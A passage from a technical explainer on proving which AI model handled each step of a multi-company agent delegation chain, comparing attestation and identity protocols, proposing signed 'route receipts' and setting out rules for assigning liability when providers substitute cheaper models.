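The protocol can't prevent an agent from reporting a false result, and none of those attacks involved one. By default, an agent reports on its own work. Prakash offers two stronger options. The agent that delegated the work can check the result and add its own signature, or an outside verifier can sign. Either could run one of the tests for model substitution before signing, but the completion block that Prakash describes doesn't record the model.

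### Protocols that name the model

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes extending OpenID Connect, a standard that many websites use for logins. The extension requires every agent's identity token to name the agent's model and the company that provides the agent, but only recommends including the model's version and an attestation. A login server issues the token before the agent starts work, so the token can't show which model handles a later step.

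*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) lists model substitution among 12 attacks that a secure system of agents must handle. Its design gives each agent a certificate naming its model and tools, and keeps a signed log of what agents send one another. It also requires evidence that the named model ran, which can come from sealed hardware, a re-run or a cryptographic proof. The design covers all three of the bicycle maker's questions, but its evidence about the model has the same limits as those methods.

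One such limit is the number of answers the customer re-runs. By Zhou's formula, a provider that passes 20 random checks could still be diluting 13.9% of requests, at a 5% risk of error. Lowering that share to 1% takes about 300 checks.

| Design | Who released the output? | Who authorized the work? | Which model ran? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Yu | Yes | Yes; with co-signing, both companies confirm it | No |
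| Laws and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| AIP (Prakash) | Yes, if the agent adds a completion block | Yes | No |
| OIDC-A (Nagabhushanaradhya) | No | Yes | Only the name given when the token was issued |
| Zhou | Yes | Yes | Yes, if hardware, re-running or a proof supports it |

### Why trust doesn't pass from hop to hop

Even if the bicycle maker has checked the sub-agent's sealed machine, and the sub-agent has checked the provider's, that may not be enough for the bicycle maker to trust the provider. Forough and colleagues explain that today's attestation systems are mainly designed for one party to check one machine, and that no current hardware can combine attestations along a chain by itself.

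Whether the bicycle maker should trust the provider depends on what the sub-agent checked. It may have confirmed that the provider's hardware was genuine without comparing the hash of the weights. It also matters when the sub-agent checked, because the provider could have loaded another model since then, or the manufacturer could have withdrawn its approval of a vulnerable chip. The bicycle maker also needs evidence that the machine the sub-agent checked produced the answers in the report, and that somebody gave the sub-agent the authority to vouch for other machines.

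A system can be built to pass trust on deliberately. In *Arca* (2026), a design for sealed cloud software, a user who can't directly contact an application checks an intermediary instead. The intermediary's attestation contains the application's public key and a hash of its software, so it applies to only one specific program. In the battery example, the sub-agent's attestation would have to contain the provider's key and the hash of the weights. The bicycle maker would also have to inspect the sub-agent's code to confirm that it rejects answers from any other machine. If the router chose a new provider at step 8, the sub-agent would need a new attestation.

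A2A, the protocol that carries the task to the sub-agent, has no built-in support for any of this, according to Forough and colleagues.

### Checking suppliers one level at a time

Tomašev and colleagues propose a method that relies less on special hardware. Each company checks its supplier's work and signs a summary, such as "quality score: 0.87, resources consumed: 5 GPU-hours". The research firm would send the bicycle maker its report and all the signed statements from further down the chain. The bicycle maker would check the report, then check that the research firm had properly verified its supplier's work. An independent company could certify the research firm's checking procedures.

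This means the bicycle maker doesn't have to understand every supplier's systems. But a certificate shows that the firm has a good procedure, not that it followed the procedure for this report, and a quality score of 0.87 doesn't show which model was used.

Tomašev and colleagues therefore also assign liability. The research firm is responsible to the bicycle maker for everything below it in the chain and can't excuse itself by blaming a supplier, but it can seek compensation from that supplier under their own contract. For long chains, they suggest "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything further down or stop and ask the original customer for new authority.

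### A receipt for step 7

None of these designs gives the bicycle maker a convenient record of which model produced each answer. In *Model Routing as a Trust Problem*, Schmalbach (2026) proposes a "route receipt" that records facts such as the requested model, the model that answered, any fallback and which details the seller has withheld. Schmalbach checked the documentation of eight AI platforms and serving programs in April 2026. Several provided parts of such a record, but none provided a portable receipt for the whole route.

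A useful receipt for the battery report would combine Schmalbach's fields with the signatures and links of the chain protocols. Suppose the claimed model is Llama 3.1 70B. The receipt for step 7 could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Request hash | Hash of the full prompt, including the history of steps 1 to 6, and a secret random number |
| Answer hash | Hash of the tool call that searches for the export regulation |
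| Claimed model | Llama 3.1 70B with 16-bit weights, as named in the request that reached the provider |
| Served model | Llama 3.1 70B with 16-bit weights, and the hash of those weights |
| Attestation | The hardware's statement that a sealed machine loaded these weights and holds the signing key |
| Fallback flag | "None"; otherwise, the reason for the switch |
| Link to the parent record | Hash of the delegation record that the bicycle maker and the research firm both signed |
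| Signature | Made with the sealed machine's key, covering all the other fields |

The research firm sends the parent record's hash with its request, so the provider can include it without learning who the bicycle maker is. The bicycle maker checks the signature and the attestation, compares the weights' hash with the published one, and confirms that the link matches its own copy of the delegation record. It can't check the request hash because it never sees the prompt, but the firm could show the prompt to an auditor in a dispute.

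*Notarized Agents* (2026) points out that several existing receipt systems leave the signing key with the company that operates the agent, and proposes that the service receiving the agent's request sign instead. Here, that service is the inference provider. Its signature stops the research firm and the router from forging receipts, but the provider may itself cheat, so the receipt also needs the attestation.

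Each field prevents a different fraud, which becomes possible if the field is missing:

- **No request hash:** the router could cut most of the history out of the prompt, pay for fewer tokens, and return a genuine answer to the shortened version.
- **No answer hash:** the router could replace the tool call with a malicious one and attach the real receipt.
- **No claimed model:** the router could order a cheaper model than the research firm had requested, then blame the provider for the switch.
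- **No served model:** a provider without sealed hardware could use a cheaper model without making any false statement about it.
- **No attestation:** the provider could sign the name of a model it didn't run.
- **No fallback flag:** a provider that switched models to save money could later claim that there had been an outage.
- **No link to the parent record:** the research firm could do one job with the claimed model and show the same receipts to several customers.
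- **No signature:** anyone handling the receipt could edit it, and the provider could deny having issued it.

Even complete receipts can't reveal a model call that has no receipt. The research firm could use the claimed model for 12 steps and a cheaper one for eight, then hand over 12 valid receipts. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) proposes marking missing events as gaps, but the person checking has to know that an event is missing. Each prompt contains the history of the task, so an auditor who saw the prompt from step 20 could check whether each earlier answer in it has a matching receipt.

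Apart from the sealed hardware, the receipts would add little overhead. If each receipt were as large as Liu and Yu's evidence for one task, 20 receipts would total about 42 kilobytes. At the speeds they measured on Amazon's servers, creating and checking all 20 would take less than 0.2 seconds.

### Objections to receipts

The research firm may not want to reveal its suppliers, since the bicycle maker could then buy from them directly, a problem Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. But the bicycle maker mainly needs to know which model was used, and the firm could prove that without naming the provider. Zhou describes signatures that let a company reveal some facts from a certificate while hiding others. The version with this and other privacy features takes 13.8 milliseconds to verify, compared with about 0.1 for the basic version. If the firm hides the provider's name, it should accept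 liability for the provider's mistakes, because the bicycle maker can't identify the provider. If the firm also wants to keep the model secret, it can sell reports based on their quality, but it shouldn't promise a particular model.

Receipts can also leak information about the customer. A competitor could discover a prompt by hashing likely prompts and checking whether one matches the hash in the receipt. The secret random number in the request hash prevents this. The links between records are harder to hide. Nagabhushanaradhya warns that delegation chains can expose how an organization works and the relationships between users and agents, and that attestations can reveal details of a company's systems. Companies should therefore share receipts only with the customers and auditors who need them.

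Carrying proof through a chain is also difficult in practice because every company has to take part. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no standard for sharing audit records between companies has been widely adopted. Zhou proves that one unverifiable agent in the middle breaks the verification of everything below it. If three sellers each had a 60% chance of supporting receipts, and their decisions were independent, all three would support them in only about 22% of chains. Receipts are still useful in an incomplete chain, because the research firm could use them to check its own provider even if it never passed them on.

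The most serious objection is that signing a statement doesn't make it true. Having an independent company vouch for the provider doesn't fully solve this, because the provider could bribe that company. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) suggests that the company should publish a signed transcript of a test that others can repeat, so customers don't have to rely on its opinion. The paper concedes that collusion would still be profitable in the short run and that some tests are expensive to repeat.

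The research firm can apply the same idea to its receipts by re-running step 7. The receipt ties the provider to both the prompt and the answer. So if the claimed model almost certainly didn't write that answer, the firm can show that the provider signed a false statement, though not that it lied on purpose.

### Who should pay

The companies could agree in advance on how to assign blame. The rules below assume that the research firm also signs its requests, so that it can't later claim it ordered a different model.

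| Evidence | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| The provider signed for the claimed model, but re-running shows that another model answered | The provider |
| The research firm's signed request names one model, and the provider's receipt records a request for another | The router |
| The receipt openly shows a different model, and the research firm used the answer without telling the bicycle maker | The research firm |
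| A signature is invalid, and each side blames the other | Both companies at that hop, until there is more evidence |
| A receipt is missing | The company that had promised to supply it |

Better evidence about who is responsible also lowers the penalty needed to deter cheating. In the earlier example with three suspects, ruling out one reduces the required penalty from about $3,160 to about $2,100, and ruling out two reduces it to about $1,050.

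Tomašev and colleagues suggest holding the payment in an independent account, along with a deposit from the company doing the work. The company gets its money unless the customer objects within a fixed period and puts up a matching deposit. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides it. This arrangement works well for missing receipts and invalid signatures because the customer can find them within seconds.

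The proposal works less well against dilution, because a customer may need thousands of requests to detect it, and by then the period for objecting to the early ones may be over. An error discovered that late affects only the company's reputation. A contract for model access should therefore let the customer reclaim money after that period if the customer can show that a signed receipt was false.
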